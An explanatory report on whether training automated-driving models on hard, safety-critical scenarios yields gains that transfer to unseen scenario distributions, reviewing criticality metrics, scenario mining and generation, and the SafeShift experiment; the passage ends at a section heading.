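# Do robustness gains from training on hard, safety-critical driving scenarios transfer to unseen scenario distributions?

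## Background: hard driving scenarios and what counts as unseen

Automated vehicles depend on models that learn from recorded or simulated traffic how other road users move and how to drive among them. These models tend to do worse in rare, dangerous situations than in ordinary traffic. Developers therefore train them further on some dangerous situations and hold out others to test whether the retrained models collide less often. Reports of improvement are common, but it is much less clear whether the improvement extends to situations that another team would have selected as dangerous, or to kinds of danger absent from the training.

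In a cut-in, another car swerves from the next lane into the short gap in front of the ego vehicle, the one the model drives. Suppose a team gathers 1,000 dangerous cut-ins, retrains its model on 800 of them and finds fewer crashes on the other 200. Perhaps the model has learned to track how fast any object is closing on its path, in which case it should also do better when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. It may instead have learned a cue specific to the collection, such as the angle at which the other car crosses the lane line, which would not help with pedestrians. Or it may just drive more slowly everywhere, which prevents some crashes of almost every kind but makes trips longer. Any of these would reduce crashes on the 200 held-out cut-ins, so the team cannot tell from that result which one happened.

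The terms "scenario" and "critical scenario" come from safety engineering. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, defines a scenario as a sequence of traffic scenes developing over time, and a critical scenario as one that carries a potential risk of harm and needs explicit investigation. The definition doesn't specify who decides which scenarios qualify. In practice, researchers select them with a rule, which may be a formula over speeds and distances, a score from a trained model, or the objective of a program that generates hazardous scenarios. Any such rule is a scoring scheme, and much of what follows depends on which scheme picked the training scenarios and which picked the test scenarios.

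### Why recordings hold so little danger

Human drivers seldom crash. In 2025 an estimated 36,640 people died on American roads, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles, according to the federal road-safety agency NHTSA (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). Injuries are more common. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a benchmark for human drivers in the areas it serves of 3.91 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, and 0.23 with a serious injury or a death. At that rate, a vehicle travels about 256,000 miles between injury crashes, which takes more than 10,000 hours at an average of 25 miles per hour. By comparison, *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) took roughly 170,000 scenes of about nine seconds each from a large public dataset, which add up to 425 hours at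 most.

Near-misses and awkward encounters are more common than crashes, but they also make up a small fraction of driving logs. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a Waymo dataset of difficult driving, describes a search through 6,391,012 miles of recordings. An automated filter, which combined hand-written rules with a language model that also processes images, kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers then discarded about 70 percent of that, leaving 0.03 percent of the original mileage. This figure depends as much on Waymo's criteria as on the roads, since a looser filter would have counted more of the same recordings as difficult.

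The scarcity of critical examples hurts learning as well as testing, and *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) gives a mathematical reason. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each following a gradient, the direction in which the network's performance improves fastest. The training program estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of examples. Suppose that a share p of the examples are critical, and that the ordinary ones contribute nothing to the gradient on average but still add noise. Liu and Feng prove that ignoring the ordinary examples leaves the expected value of the estimate unchanged, while including them multiplies its variance by at least 1/p. If p is 0.03 percent, that factor is more than 3,000.

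The proof also assumes that the squared gradient is on average as large on ordinary examples as on critical ones, which Liu and Feng think is roughly true early in training. The assumption that ordinary examples contribute nothing suits their own application, in which they train simulated traffic to attack a car under test, because an attacker learns nothing from uneventful driving. It suits a driving model less well, because the model has to learn skills such as lane keeping from ordinary driving. So the factor of 3,000 is better read as an illustration than as a forecast for any particular driving model. The problem also gets worse as the model improves, because a safer model produces fewer critical events to learn from.

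The theorem takes the set of critical examples as given, and Liu and Feng say that defining this set is hard and depends on the task. The chosen definition therefore determines which examples a model learns from when it is trained on critical scenarios.

### Mining danger and manufacturing it

Seeking out dangerous situations on public roads puts other people at risk, and waiting for them to occur takes too long. Liu and Feng estimate that evaluating an automated vehicle requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Developers therefore either mine critical scenarios from existing recordings or generate new ones.

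Mining means scoring recorded scenes and keeping those that score high. Stoler and colleagues argue for it in *SafeShift* because recordings capture real human behaviour, whereas simulated behaviour and physics can leave a model unprepared for real roads. Mining rules vary considerably. Xu and colleagues sort their logs into 11 categories, including cut-ins, construction zones, pedestrians, cyclists, special vehicles, and stray objects such as animals or furniture. *nuReasoning* (2026), another dataset of unusual driving, uses a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate each clip from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge by what the ego vehicle does. A strange roadside object that doesn't affect the driving scores only a 3 or a 4.

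A scenario generator alters recorded or simulated traffic so that the ego vehicle meets a hazard. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) sorts the methods into those that imitate risky scenes in real data, those that build scenes from traffic rules and accident statistics, and adversarial ones, in which the surrounding traffic learns or is given behaviour that endangers the ego vehicle. Adversarial methods dominate, and a common approach is to keep the map and most of the traffic from a recorded scene but rewrite one vehicle's path so that it threatens the ego vehicle. The *SafeShift* group adopted this approach a year later in *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024), arguing that recorded datasets contain so few critical scenes that developers have to generate them.

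Each approach misses different things. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators listed about 80 hazard types from their own driving experience, then dropped those that depend on appearance rather than behaviour, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris, because their simulator could hardly reproduce them. The more than 50 types that remained all involve how road users interact. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, cautions that steering a generator towards hazards may collapse its output onto a few corner cases.

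Mining formulas can also miss hard scenarios. They commonly use time to collision, which is the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed. Xu and colleagues point out that this is hard to measure for a flock of birds, so a scheme based on time to collision alone could miss the birds even if the driver had to brake hard.

### Models, tests and data

Most of the evidence on extra training concerns three kinds of model, which differ in their inputs and in what counts as a collision.

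A trajectory predictor uses a map and the recent positions of the road users in a scene to predict where each of them will go over the next several seconds, usually as a handful of possible paths with a confidence value for each. It does not drive the vehicle. A separate planner uses the predictions to look for a path free of conflicts. Researchers calculate a predictor's collision rate by laying a predicted path over the recorded paths of the other road users and counting overlaps, which are not physical collisions.

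Reinforcement-learning drivers control a simulated vehicle and learn by trial and error from a reward. In *SEAL*, the driver receives simulated laser distance readings and directions to its destination, and it sends back steering and acceleration ten times a second. An attempt ends when the vehicle reaches its goal, hits another road user or leaves the road. Researchers can therefore count successes separately from attempts without a crash, which matters if a driver has learned to avoid collisions by swerving off the road.

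Camera-based planners, often called end-to-end models, turn images directly into a path for the ego vehicle. Xu and colleagues group current designs into planners that first merge the sensor data into a view from above, planners built on large language models that accept images, and planners that use diffusion, which refines random noise into candidate paths. Such a planner can fail by choosing a bad path or by not recognising the hazard. Extra training on scenarios with aggressive cars might improve its choice of path but do little to help it recognise a fallen scooter.

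Researchers test these models in two ways. Open-loop testing compares a model's output with a recording, and the output has no effect on the recorded scene. The usual measure is the average distance between the proposed path and the recorded driver's path. This measure penalises a planner that steers left around an obstacle if the human went right, so Xu and colleagues have experts rate several paths for the same moment from 0 to 10. Open-loop scores can also overstate how good a model is. On one popular dataset, planners that only extrapolate the car's past motion, without using the cameras, have scored well.

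In closed-loop testing, the model's actions change what happens next. If the car drifts half a metre in the first second, it starts the next second from the wrong place, and errors can accumulate. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that failures hidden in open-loop tests appear once the ego vehicle executes its own plan. Closed-loop tests can still be unrealistic if the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the ego vehicle. In *SEAL*, every road user except the ego vehicle and its one adversary repeats its recorded path. A recorded car behind the ego vehicle will not slow down if the ego vehicle brakes where the original human driver did not, so some rear-end crashes in such tests may be due more to the replay than to the model's driving.

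Five datasets and simulators recur:

- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds recorded paths of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians with maps, and serves mainly for motion prediction; it lacks full camera images.
- nuScenes is a collection of real drives with camera and other sensor data, made for perception research and since adopted for open-loop tests of camera-based planners.
- nuPlan pairs a large set of recorded drives with a simulator for planners; NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that sits between open-loop and closed-loop testing, uses a filtered version of it.
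- CARLA is an open-source simulator with artificial towns and rendered camera images, in which researchers can script hazards.
- MetaDrive is a lighter simulator that can rebuild recorded Waymo scenes, and reinforcement-learning drivers can train in it for a million steps or more.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

Almost every study in this area tests models on scenarios that were not used in training. But studies use "unseen" to describe very different tests, and what a drop in collisions can show depends on the test.

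A same-scheme test uses new scenarios produced by the same rule as the training scenarios. Examples include the team's 200 held-out cut-ins and new scenes from the generator that supplied the training hazards. A good result rules out memorization of particular scenes, but the model may still have adapted to regularities in the rule, such as attacks that always come from the adjacent lane.

A cross-scheme test uses scenarios selected or generated by a different rule from the one behind the training scenarios. The team might test its retrained model on clips that *nuReasoning* rates 7 or above, or on attacks from another generator. The hazards can still be cut-ins, but a different criterion was used to classify them as dangerous. How demanding the test is depends on how much the two schemes differ. If both use time to collision, they may select nearly the same scenes.

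A new-hazard test evaluates a model on types of danger missing from its training, such as pedestrians when it trained on cut-ins, or an unfamiliar road layout. *SEAL* (Stoler et al.) cites CARNOVEL, a benchmark that tests driving models on scenario types they have not trained on, such as roundabouts. The new hazard is rarely completely absent from the training data. Recorded city traffic has pedestrians in the background of many cut-ins, so a model may have encountered them often without ever having had to react to them. A new hazard also does not require a new generation scheme, since one generator can produce cut-ins for training and oncoming cars for the test.

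Most published gains come from same-scheme tests. In *SEAL*, Stoler and colleagues criticize many earlier works on drivers trained against generated attacks, listing four, for evaluating their drivers on a held-out part of their own generated scenarios. Researchers call scenarios in-distribution when they come from the same source and rule as the training scenarios, and out-of-distribution when they do not, but they draw the boundary differently, so the label is a poor guide to the type of test. In *SafeShift*, the out-of-distribution scenes are those with the highest danger scores in the dataset. They are harder than anything in training, but the formula used to select them also ranked the training scenes. Transfer here means an improvement that also appears in a cross-scheme or new-hazard test.

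## How a driving scenario is scored as critical

Whether two scoring schemes pick the same scenes depends first on what they measure. Most schemes build on a few formulas that traffic engineers devised, largely in the 1970s, to study near-misses as well as crashes. Developers of automated vehicles have since adopted these formulas, and *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2022) reviews many of the variants now in use.

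### Four measures and a disagreement

Three of the common measures suit situations where one vehicle follows another. Let v₁ be the speed of the vehicle behind, v₂ the speed of the vehicle ahead, and d the gap between them.

- Time to collision (TTC) is d / (v₁ − v₂), the time until contact if both vehicles hold their speeds. It is infinite if the gap isn't closing.
- Time headway is d / v₁, the time the rear vehicle needs to reach the spot where the front vehicle is now.
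- Required deceleration, usually abbreviated DRAC (deceleration rate to avoid a crash), is (v₁ − v₂)² / 2d.
- Post-encroachment time (PET) applies to crossing paths. It is the time between the first road user leaving the shared patch of road and the second one entering it.

The DRAC formula follows from basic mechanics. If the front vehicle holds its speed and the rear one brakes at a constant rate a, the gap shrinks by (v₁ − v₂)² / 2a before the two speeds match. Setting that distance equal to the initial gap d and solving for a gives the lowest constant deceleration that avoids a collision.

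Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 10 metres behind another car at the same speed. Its headway is half a second, which most people would call tailgating. But the gap isn't closing, so its time to collision (TTC) is infinite and its required deceleration is zero. Suppose a different car, also at 20 m/s, approaches a stopped car 60 metres ahead. Its headway is a comfortable 3 seconds, but its TTC is also 3 seconds, and it has to brake at 20² / (2 × 60), or about 3.3 m/s², to stop in time. A filter that keeps headways below 1 second selects the first scene and drops the second, while a filter that keeps TTCs below 4 seconds does the reverse.

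Both filters are defensible. TTC and DRAC measure a conflict that has already started, whereas headway measures how much room there will be if one starts. The tailgater is safe as long as the car in front keeps its speed. But if that car brakes at 6 m/s² and the tailgater reacts one second later, the tailgater must brake at about 8.6 m/s² to avoid a crash, which is close to the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road.

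TTC has a different problem at junctions. Its simplest form treats each vehicle as a point moving at constant speed, and it is finite only if both points will be in the same place at the same moment. Westhofen and colleagues note that this rarely happens when paths cross, so TTC is infinite in many scenes at intersections. If one car clears a junction 0.8 seconds before another enters it, the PET is 0.8 seconds, but this form of TTC may stay infinite throughout. However, PET can't be calculated until both road users have passed.

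Newer versions of TTC predict each vehicle's full footprint and find when the footprints first overlap, which extends the measure to turning and crossing traffic. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), the one-dimensional and two-dimensional versions differ by roughly 20 percent even when the TTC is below 1.5 seconds. So two teams that both filter by TTC may select different scenes.

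Studies may also choose different cut-offs. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, reports no consensus on what a time-to-collision (TTC) between about 1 and 2.5 seconds means, because many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. According to the paper, such measures reliably rank encounters by severity but are unreliable for estimating the absolute risk of a crash. Scenario selection needs only a ranking, but that ranking still depends on which measure is used.

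### From pairs of vehicles to a scene score

A typical scene in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains about 49 vehicles and 91 time steps, so each formula produces thousands of values that must be reduced to one number. Westhofen and colleagues list the usual options, including the minimum, maximum, mean and sum, and conclude that nobody can yet say which is best in general. The choice affects which scenes rank highest. Minimum time to collision (TTC) favours scenes with a single very close moment, while the total time spent below a TTC threshold favours scenes in which one car stays close to hitting another for several seconds.

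The SafeShift score shows how many such choices go into one ranking. Stoler and colleagues start from two sets of features. Individual features describe a single road user: speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), time spent waiting, difference from the speed limit, share of time spent following a lane, and how far the path departs from common types of path in the dataset. Social features describe a pair of road users. They include headway, TTC, DRAC, actual overlaps between the two, and how unusual their joint movement is. Two more compare the times at which the pair would reach a common point, which is either a place where their paths meet or a feature of the road such as a crosswalk. The score then takes four steps:

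1. Convert each feature so that a higher value means more danger (TTC becomes 1/TTC, for instance), and keep the highest value it reaches at any time in the scene.
2. Multiply each of these maxima by a fixed weight and add them up. The result is one individual score per road user and one social score per pair.
3. Add each road user's individual score to the social scores of all the pairs it belongs to.
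4. Add up the results for everyone in the scene, giving more weight to those who come close to a road user whose path the dataset asks models to predict. Then adjust the total for the number of road users present.

The weights can decide which of two scenes ranks higher. Take the two cars from the earlier example, use only headway, TTC and DRAC, and invert the first two. The tailgating car has values of 2, 0 and 0, and the car approaching the stopped one has values of 0.33, 0.33 and 3.33. With equal weights, the second car wins by 4 to 2. If headway counts three times as much, the first car wins by 6 to 4.7. (These weights are only for illustration.)

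SafeShift takes its weights from *An Automated Analysis Framework for Trajectory Datasets* (Glasmacher, Krajewski and Eckstein, 2022), whose framework was designed for overhead recordings of fixed sites, such as drone footage of intersections. That framework multiplies an interaction score by an anomaly score to get a relevance score, on the grounds that a car turning at an empty intersection may be unusual but matters little until it encounters another road user. SafeShift adds its components instead, so a driver who speeds and brakes hard can raise the score with nobody nearby.

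Traffic density also affects the score. Each road user receives a social score from every pair it belongs to, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of road users. Dividing by the number of road users would therefore remove only part of the effect of density. This effect may not be a flaw, since crowded streets do contain more potential conflicts.

*ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a later toolkit that shares several authors with SafeShift, changes the score again. It caps each feature at a threshold, whereas Stoler and colleagues had deliberately avoided thresholds. One reason for a cap is that DRAC grows without limit as the gap approaches zero, so a single tiny gap could dominate a whole scene's score. The toolkit caps DRAC at 20 m/s², about twice the deceleration a car can achieve. It also recalibrates the weights for each dataset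 and adds a multiplier for encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. The two versions of the SafeShift score may therefore select different scenes.

The same percentile also doesn't mean the same level of danger in every dataset. When Navarro and colleagues scored 5,000 scenes from each of three datasets, the Waymo scores extended past 10, while those from nuPlan and Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded city traffic, tailed off before that point. They link this to Waymo's denser vehicle traffic. The most critical fifth of one dataset might therefore look fairly ordinary in another.

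### Scoring what might have happened

Any score based only on the recording can miss a hazard that the driver handled well. If a driver sees a child near the kerb and slows down early, the car never comes close and the time to collision (TTC) stays high, although a distracted driver might have hit the child. Stoler and colleagues try to find such scenes by also scoring what would have happened if a road user had carried on as before.

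The re-scoring method identifies the lanes a road user followed in the opening part of the scene, then extends its path along those lanes at constant speed, or straight ahead if it had no lane. It compares this imagined path with the recorded paths of everyone else and calculates the usual features, repeating the process for each road user. Each road user keeps the higher of its recorded and imagined scores, so re-scoring never lowers a score.

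To test whether the re-scoring mattered, they built five variants of the score. For each variant, they held out the top-scoring fifth of scenes and trained the same trajectory predictor on the rest. When the score used only recorded paths, the predictor's collision rate was 115 percent higher on the held-out scenes than on ordinary validation scenes. With the full method, it was 127 percent higher. Two other variants that also used imagined paths produced smaller increases than the recorded-only score, at 111 and 104 percent. One extended every road user's path at once, and the other took the higher of that score and the recorded-only score. The gain from the full method was modest and depended on moving one road user at a time.

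Carrying on can also produce a collision where there is no hidden hazard. A car approaching a queue at a red light, for example, will run into it if the driver doesn't brake. Navarro and colleagues ran a similar test in which they replaced one road user's path at a time with motion at constant velocity. They kept the replacement that raised the danger score most, provided it passed a set threshold. In 34.4 percent of Waymo scenes, that replacement was of the ego vehicle's path, so that it no longer reacted to others, compared with 28.3 percent in Argoverse 2 and 19.7 percent in nuPlan. In a further 36 to 40 percent of scenes in each dataset, it was of another road user's path. They suspect that an unresponsive ego vehicle matters most where another vehicle is within reach, as in queues or at intersections. If so, many of the scenes whose scores rise on re-scoring could be routine stops.

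*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer et al., 2025) also alters the scene, but lets the other road users respond. It changes one road user's past or future path, uses a trajectory predictor to forecast everyone's movements with and without the change, and measures how far the two forecasts differ. A scene s scores D(F(s), F(G(s))), where F is the predictor, G the alteration and D a distance between forecasts. Braking in a tight merge scores higher than braking on an empty street because it changes the forecasts for several other road users.

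The best version of the score had a correlation of more than 0.82 with a model trained on people's judgements of which of two scenes was more interactive. That is good evidence that the score captures interaction, but a busy, orderly merge can be highly interactive without being dangerous. The score also depends on the predictor F, since a different predictor could forecast different reactions to the same change.

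### Difficult for whom?

SafeShift's score is computed without a driving model under test, but it still depends on the skill of the recorded drivers, who shaped the gaps and speeds that go into it. Ponn, Breitfuß and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, argue that this dependence makes criticality a poor way to choose test cases. They call a scenario critical if a particular driver performs badly in it, which can be known only afterwards, and complex if the surrounding traffic makes it hard for any driver. A scenario that was critical for the recorded human driver may not be critical for an automated vehicle.

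Ponn and colleagues rated complexity from 0 to 1 using 13 attributes, such as the number of surrounding vehicles, how predictable those vehicles are and how much of the view they block. They weighted the attributes partly using a survey of experts. One scene that earlier researchers had presented as critical scored only 0.37, close to the average of 0.38. The traffic was moving at about 20 km/h and there was enough space to swerve. Ponn and colleagues thought the human had driven badly in an easy situation.

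They then put a simple automated driver, built from standard functions such as lane keeping and emergency braking, into 650 scenes each of the lowest, average and highest complexity. After they removed crashes that were not the automated driver's fault, it crashed in 2 of 645 scenes in the lowest group, 13 of 595 in the average group and 22 of 416 in the highest. Crashes were more common in more complex scenes, but the automated driver still got through about 95 percent of the remaining scenes in the highest group without one. The original recordings contained no crashes, so human drivers had managed the scenes where the automated driver failed. The removals complicate the comparison because they took out 234 of the 650 most complex scenes. Some of the removed crashes happened because the surrounding cars only replayed their recorded paths, as in *SEAL*.

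The scene isn't fully separated from the driver either. Two of the 13 attributes, the ego vehicle's time gap to other traffic and the number of actions it takes, depend on how the recorded driver behaved. Ponn and colleagues acknowledge this, since road users influence one another throughout a scene.

Other schemes make the model's difficulty the criterion. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, compares three ways of finding important examples among more than 100,000 Waymo scenes:

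- The rule-based score combines abrupt changes of movement, converging paths, closeness to the road edge, distance from the lane centre and the number of road users nearby.
- The disagreement score comes from five small models, each trained to imitate the recorded driver on a different 80 percent of the data. It is high where their proposed accelerations and turns differ most.
- The rarity score is high where the recorded driver did something uncommon, such as braking hard or turning sharply.

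Model disagreement and the rarity of the driver's action can easily differ. If a driver waits while a pedestrian decides whether to cross, the five models may output different next actions even though waiting is common. A sharp turn at an empty junction might be rare and still cause no disagreement. A disagreement score also depends on the models that produced it. After more training, the same five models could agree on scenes where they once disagreed, so the set of hard scenes would change even though the recordings had not.

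Guillen-Perez trained reinforcement-learning drivers by sampling high-scoring examples more often, using three scores that were each applied to single moments and to whole scenes. On the same 1,000 held-out scenes, the collision rate was 14 percent with ordinary sampling and between 5.5 and 11.5 percent with the scores. The lowest rate came from scoring single moments by how much models disagreed. The comparison doesn't include how many examples the scores had in common, so their similar benefits could come from overlapping selections or from different ones that helped equally.

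A scenario generator's objective can also depend on how one particular driving model reacts, in which case the scenes it generates may be hard mainly for that model.

### How far the measures agree

Counts of how many scenes two scoring schemes both select are hard to find. Most of the evidence is correlations between individual measures, which only indirectly show how much the schemes' selections overlap.

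Stoler and colleagues measured how the features of the SafeShift score correlate with one another on Waymo data. Speed, acceleration and jerk tended to rise together, and so did the two measures based on reaching a common point. Most other features were only weakly correlated, even TTC and headway, which both describe one vehicle following another. Stoler and colleagues took this as a sign that the features complement each other, which is a sensible reason to combine them. It also means that filtering by TTC alone would probably select rather different scenes than filtering by headway alone.

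Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, found that the established measures they compared on nuScenes data, including TTC, headway and DRAC, all correlated with one another above 0.69. This seems at first to be the opposite of what Stoler and colleagues found, but Kaul and colleagues studied mistakes by object-detection systems, such as a missed car or a phantom one, rather than whole scenes. They also correlated ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, while Stoler and colleagues correlated the values themselves.

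Kaul and colleagues compared DRAC with a second measure of required braking that also takes the other vehicle's acceleration into account, and the agreement between the two depended heavily on which cases were included. Their rank correlation was 0.30 when a loose test decided which missed objects could possibly lead to a collision, and 0.68 under a stricter test that kept only 2 percent of them. A correlation from one collection of traffic therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

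The study's comparison of thresholds shows how much two filters can differ in the objects they select, but not which filter is right. Among 3,237 missed objects that would have required braking harder than 3 m/s², 42 percent never had a time-to-collision (TTC) below 2 seconds, and 32 percent had a TTC above 4 seconds. A TTC filter at those thresholds would have excluded them. However, many of these objects posed no threat, because the braking test ignored lanes and so included vehicles on the far side of the road. In the more serious cases among missed cars, roughly 90 percent of the objects were outside the ego vehicle's path.

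Two teams can select different scenes as critical even if their danger scores are fairly highly correlated. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, only about 56 percent of the scenes in the top fifth of one are also in the top fifth of the other, compared with 20 percent by chance. Real danger scores have long tails, so the overlap may be higher or lower.

Westhofen and colleagues recommend combining several measures when an evaluation has to cover many kinds of traffic. They describe a measure's quality by its sensitivity (the share of truly critical scenarios it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless scenarios it does not flag). Calculating either one requires a trusted list of which scenarios are truly critical. Without it, nobody can tell which of two measures is wrong when they disagree about a scenario.

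Generated scenarios vary at least as much. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used one scale to grade scenarios from four generators, all working from nuScenes scenes, as hard, medium or easy. It graded as hard 91.7 percent of the 121 scenarios from Bezier-CAT, 73.3 percent of the 30 from STRIVE, 46.2 percent of the 13 from SafeSim and 7.2 percent of the 362 from CARS, the paper's own generator. The percentages for STRIVE and SafeSim are rough because the samples are so small, but the gap between Bezier-CAT and CARS is too wide to put down to chance. Both of these generators produce what their developers regard as adversarial traffic, but a driving model trained on one would encounter a very different level of danger from a model trained on the other.

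## The SafeShift experiment: testing on the highest-scoring scenes

Stoler and colleagues devised the SafeShift score to test how a trajectory predictor performs on the most dangerous scenes in a dataset after training only on the others, and whether a change in training could help. Their change reduced collisions on the dangerous scenes, but the collision rates they published for ordinary scenes, before and after the change, show that the improvement was not specific to those scenes.

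### One dataset, three splits

Stoler and colleagues split their roughly 170,000 Waymo scenes in three ways, each time with about 135,000 for training and validation and about 35,000 for testing. Validation scenes come from the same pool as the training scenes, but the model doesn't train on them, so they measure how well it handles new scenes of a familiar kind.

- The Uniform split assigns scenes at random.
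- The Clusters split groups scenes by features such as the shape of the lanes, then holds out some of the groups. It follows a method by Ye, Zhou and Wang that takes no account of danger.
- The Scoring split holds out the 20 percent of scenes with the highest SafeShift scores and divides the rest at random between training and validation.

The held-out scenes in the Scoring split have more U-turns, larger intersections and many more pedestrians and cyclists moving among the vehicles. The remaining scenes still include lane changes and moderately risky intersections, so they aren't all easy.

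Stoler and colleagues trained two predictors on each split. MTR, short for Motion Transformer, led the public leaderboard for Waymo's data at the time. A-VRNN, a recurrent network that processes a scene one time step at a time, is much less accurate than MTR. Both take neighbouring road users into account, but neither is specifically designed to favour safe paths.

### What counts as a collision

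The collision rate in this study is the average number of collisions per predicted path, so a rate of 0.100 means about one collision for every ten paths. A predicted path collides when it meets another road user's recorded track at the same moment. Each road user it hits counts as one collision, however many time steps the contact lasts. The published rates give equal weight to vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so cyclists account for a third of the average even though they are far rarer than cars.

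By this measure, even the recorded paths collide with one another, at a rate of 0.008 to 0.009 in the Uniform split. Real crashes are far rarer, so most of these overlaps are probably tracking errors or people walking close together.

The recorded traffic also can't react to a predicted path. Suppose a car and a van reach a junction together, and in the recording the van goes first. A good predictor might output one path in which the car waits and another in which it goes ahead. The second path runs into the recorded van and counts as a collision, although the van's driver would probably have waited if the car had gone. Some collisions therefore reflect reasonable uncertainty about who goes first, and a predictor can lower its collision rate by leaving out plausible paths like the second one.

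### More collisions at almost the same accuracy

These are the collision rates before any remediation:

| Split | Paths | Validation | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Recorded | 0.008 | 0.009 | +12.5% |
| Uniform | MTR | 0.062 | 0.061 | −1.6% |
| Uniform | A-VRNN | 0.057 | 0.058 | +1.8% |
| Clusters | Recorded | 0.009 | 0.007 | −22% |
| Clusters | MTR | 0.060 | 0.051 | −15% |
| Clusters | A-VRNN | 0.062 | 0.049 | −21% |
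| Scoring | Recorded | 0.005 | 0.017 | +240% |
| Scoring | MTR | 0.044 | 0.100 | +127% |
| Scoring | A-VRNN | 0.042 | 0.099 | +136% |

Both predictors had lower collision rates on the unfamiliar kinds of scene in the Clusters split, which Stoler and colleagues attribute to the grouping being unrelated to safety. But in the Scoring split, collision rates more than doubled.

MTR's accuracy hardly changed, though. Its average displacement error, the mean distance between the recorded path and the closest of its predicted paths, was 0.72 metres on the validation scenes and 0.74 metres on the top-scoring test scenes. Its error at the final moment was 1.59 metres on both. Errors of about the same size led to more collisions in the test scenes, possibly because road users pass closer to one another there. An error of 0.7 metres is more likely to lead to a collision when the next car is half a metre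 away than when it is three metres away.

Part of the rise in collision rate comes from how the test scenes were selected. The SafeShift score counts actual overlaps between road users, so a test set of top-scoring scenes will contain more of them. The collision rate for recorded paths rises by 0.012, about a fifth of MTR's rise of 0.056. Selection probably accounts for more than a fifth, because the score also favours short gaps and crowded scenes, where a predicted path is more likely to hit someone.

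A rough calculation from the table suggests that the extra collisions on top-scoring scenes did not come from a lack of training on such scenes, as the label "out-of-distribution" might imply. The MTR trained without the top-scoring fifth had a collision rate of 0.044 on scenes from the lower four-fifths and 0.100 on the top fifth, which works out to about 0.8 × 0.044 + 0.2 × 0.100, or 0.055, across the whole dataset. The MTR trained on random scenes, including dangerous ones, had a rate of 0.061 on a random test set. The corresponding figures for A-VRNN are 0.053 and 0.058. If missing experience had caused the extra collisions, the models that never trained on top-scoring scenes should have had higher overall rates, but their rates were slightly lower.

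This calculation, which isn't in the paper, is only approximate, because the mix of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists differs between the sets. Running the randomly trained MTR on top-scoring scenes alone would be a better test. Still, most of the rise in collisions seems to come from the scenes themselves. If so, a remedy could reduce collisions by less than the doubling suggests, since a model with full access to dangerous scenes might collide on them nearly as often.

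### Three changes to training

The remediation has three parts, two of which use the danger score.

The first part changes how much each mistake counts. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is, and training adjusts the network to reduce the total. Stoler and colleagues multiply each road user's share of the loss by that road user's score, so a mistake about a road user with a score of 6 counts three times as much as the same mistake about one with a score of 2. The weights draw on the recorded future, but they don't reveal it to the network because they only affect the size of the adjustments. Training uses only the lower-scoring four-fifths of scenes, so the heaviest weights go to moderately dangerous situations.

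The second part gives the predictor a danger score for each road user as an additional input. The future is unknown at prediction time, so this version of the score uses only the observed movement, extended forward at constant speed. A small network converts the score into a set of numbers and attaches them to the predictor's internal summary of that road user. Because the test set consists of high-scoring scenes, many of its input scores will have been rare in training.

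The third part is a collision-aware loss. A predictor outputs several paths for each road user. The loss treats the path with the fewest collisions against other road users' recorded tracks as the correct one, and trains the predictor to put more confidence in it. The loss needs no danger score, and its target is close to what the collision rate measures. It should matter only in a minority of scenes, because most predicted paths hit nothing and many will tie for the fewest collisions.

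### What the remediation changed

The collision rate on the Scoring split's test set fell by 14 percent for MTR and by 6 percent for A-VRNN, an average of 10 percent. The full results are less tidy:

| Measure | MTR before | MTR after | A-VRNN before | A-VRNN after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate, validation | 0.044 | 0.037 | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Collision rate, test | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.099 | 0.093 |
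| Average displacement error, validation | 0.72 m | 0.83 m | 1.99 m | 1.76 m |
| Average displacement error, test | 0.74 m | 0.89 m | 2.13 m | 1.91 m |

To find out which part was responsible, Stoler and colleagues also trained MTR with only some of the changes. Using the score alone raised the test collision rate by 3 percent. The collision-aware loss alone cut it by 7 percent, and the two together cut it by 14 percent.

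If the separate effects had multiplied, the total would have been a cut of about 4 percent, since 1.03 × 0.93 is 0.96. The score therefore seems to help only when used with the collision-aware loss, perhaps because the weights concentrate that loss on road users whose paths might cross someone else's. But luck could account for some of the pattern, because training the same network twice can give somewhat different results, and the experiment used one predictor, found differences of only a few percentage points, and reported no error bars.

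The collision-aware loss doesn't depend on how danger is defined, so its 7 percent gain has a fair chance of transferring to scenes selected by another rule. The rest of the gain relies on training weights from the same formula that selected the test scenes. If a different formula selected the test scenes, those weights might emphasise examples that have little to do with them. Weighting may also have little effect by itself on a network large enough to fit all its training examples, which would be consistent with the 3 percent rise.

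### Ordinary scenes improved just as much

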